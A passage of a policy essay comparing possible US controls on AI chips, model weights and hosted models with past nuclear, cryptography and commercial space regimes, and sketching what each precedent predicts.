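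Space differs from the other two private industries in the licence row. It is illegal to launch a rocket or sell pictures from orbit without approval, whereas an American could always sell encryption within the country. The only inputs cryptography needs are an ordinary computer and a good idea. Satellite parts and AI chips need a licence mainly for export, while the nuclear laws also covered domestic buyers.

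The controls on nuclear, cryptographic and space know-how covered whole fields and applied to foreigners inside the United States. The only such control on AI that took effect covered two models for eighteen days in June 2026. The scores for the state as customer do not account for timing. The state created the market for codes and rockets before civilian buyers arrived, whereas AI companies found civilian customers first.

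The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 is a binding agreement that bans nuclear weapons in orbit and makes each government responsible for authorising and supervising its own companies. It does not provide for inspections of satellites.

If each step between "no", "partly" and "yes" counts as one point, the AI column is 4 points from cryptography, 5 from space and 8 from either nuclear law. The difference in distance between cryptography and space means little, because a different judgement in one row would close it. The difference between these two and nuclear technology is more reliable, because several judgements would have to change to close it.

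### Where the comparisons fail

Cryptography matches AI best where the product is information that anyone can copy. Meta could not recall LLaMA's weights after they leaked, just as prosecutors could not recall PGP. The comparison is poor for building a new frontier model. A student could write Snuffle in fewer than four printed pages, but training a rival to GPT-6 Astra takes far more than a student with an ordinary computer.

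Commercial space is a better match in that, like frontier AI, it involves expensive private projects that sell to the state. Starlink has millions of subscribers, but launches and satellite images have few direct civilian buyers, so a halt to imaging over one region would inconvenience far fewer people than the loss of Fable 5 did.

Neither cryptography nor commercial space raised fears of a catastrophe on the scale that many AI researchers describe. The NSA feared losing intelligence, and Congress feared that China would build better missiles. Such losses are serious but gradual, so officials could trade some security for exports and correct a mistake later. If an AI system could help kill millions of people, foreign competition would be a weaker reason to relax controls. The nuclear comparison is strongest on this point, if officials come to believe the warnings.

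### A mixture of precedents

One way to combine the precedents is to control chips with the methods used for nuclear technology and to expect controls on models to fail as controls on encryption did. This division is useful, but it leaves out the most important American models, whose weights stay on the companies' own servers.

A model of that kind has more in common with an imaging satellite. Customers receive the output but not the model or satellite itself. The operator is a known company, and officials can order it to pause the service or refuse certain customers. The export order against Anthropic worked like shutter control, except that no licence had specified in advance when the government could use that power or for how long.

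Nuclear accounting may be the closest precedent for chips, the history of encryption for published weights, and satellite licensing for models that companies run as a service. A company can move its model from the satellite precedent to the encryption one by publishing the weights. If American rules on hosted models became too strict, customers could turn to published Chinese models, as European banks turned to Brokat for encryption.

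### What each precedent predicts

If the nuclear precedent holds, the state will extend its control to its own companies, by requiring licences for domestic chip purchases or taking over a laboratory. A law that does either by the end of 2028 would be evidence for the precedent.

If AI follows cryptography, attempts to restrict published models will weaken as foreign ones catch up, and a lighter system of notices and reviews will remain. Courts would protect papers and source code before they protected weights. This could take a long time, since 23 years passed between Meyer's letter and the relaxation of 2000, so a new control on weights in 2027 would not refute the prediction. The prediction would look doubtful if the control lasted for years while equally good foreign models were free to download.

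If AI follows the space precedent, Congress will turn improvised orders into a licence for the most capable hosted models. The licence would let the government suspend a service for a limited time, and its conditions would end once foreign companies offered equally good services. Federal agencies would also become larger customers.

That outcome depends on a bargain that may be harder to reach with AI companies. Satellite companies accepted shutter control because they could not legally sell sharp images without a licence. AI companies already sell their best models, so the government has less to offer them. It could offer a guarantee against sudden orders like the one in June 2026, but a company that has never received such an order has little reason to give up its freedom in return.
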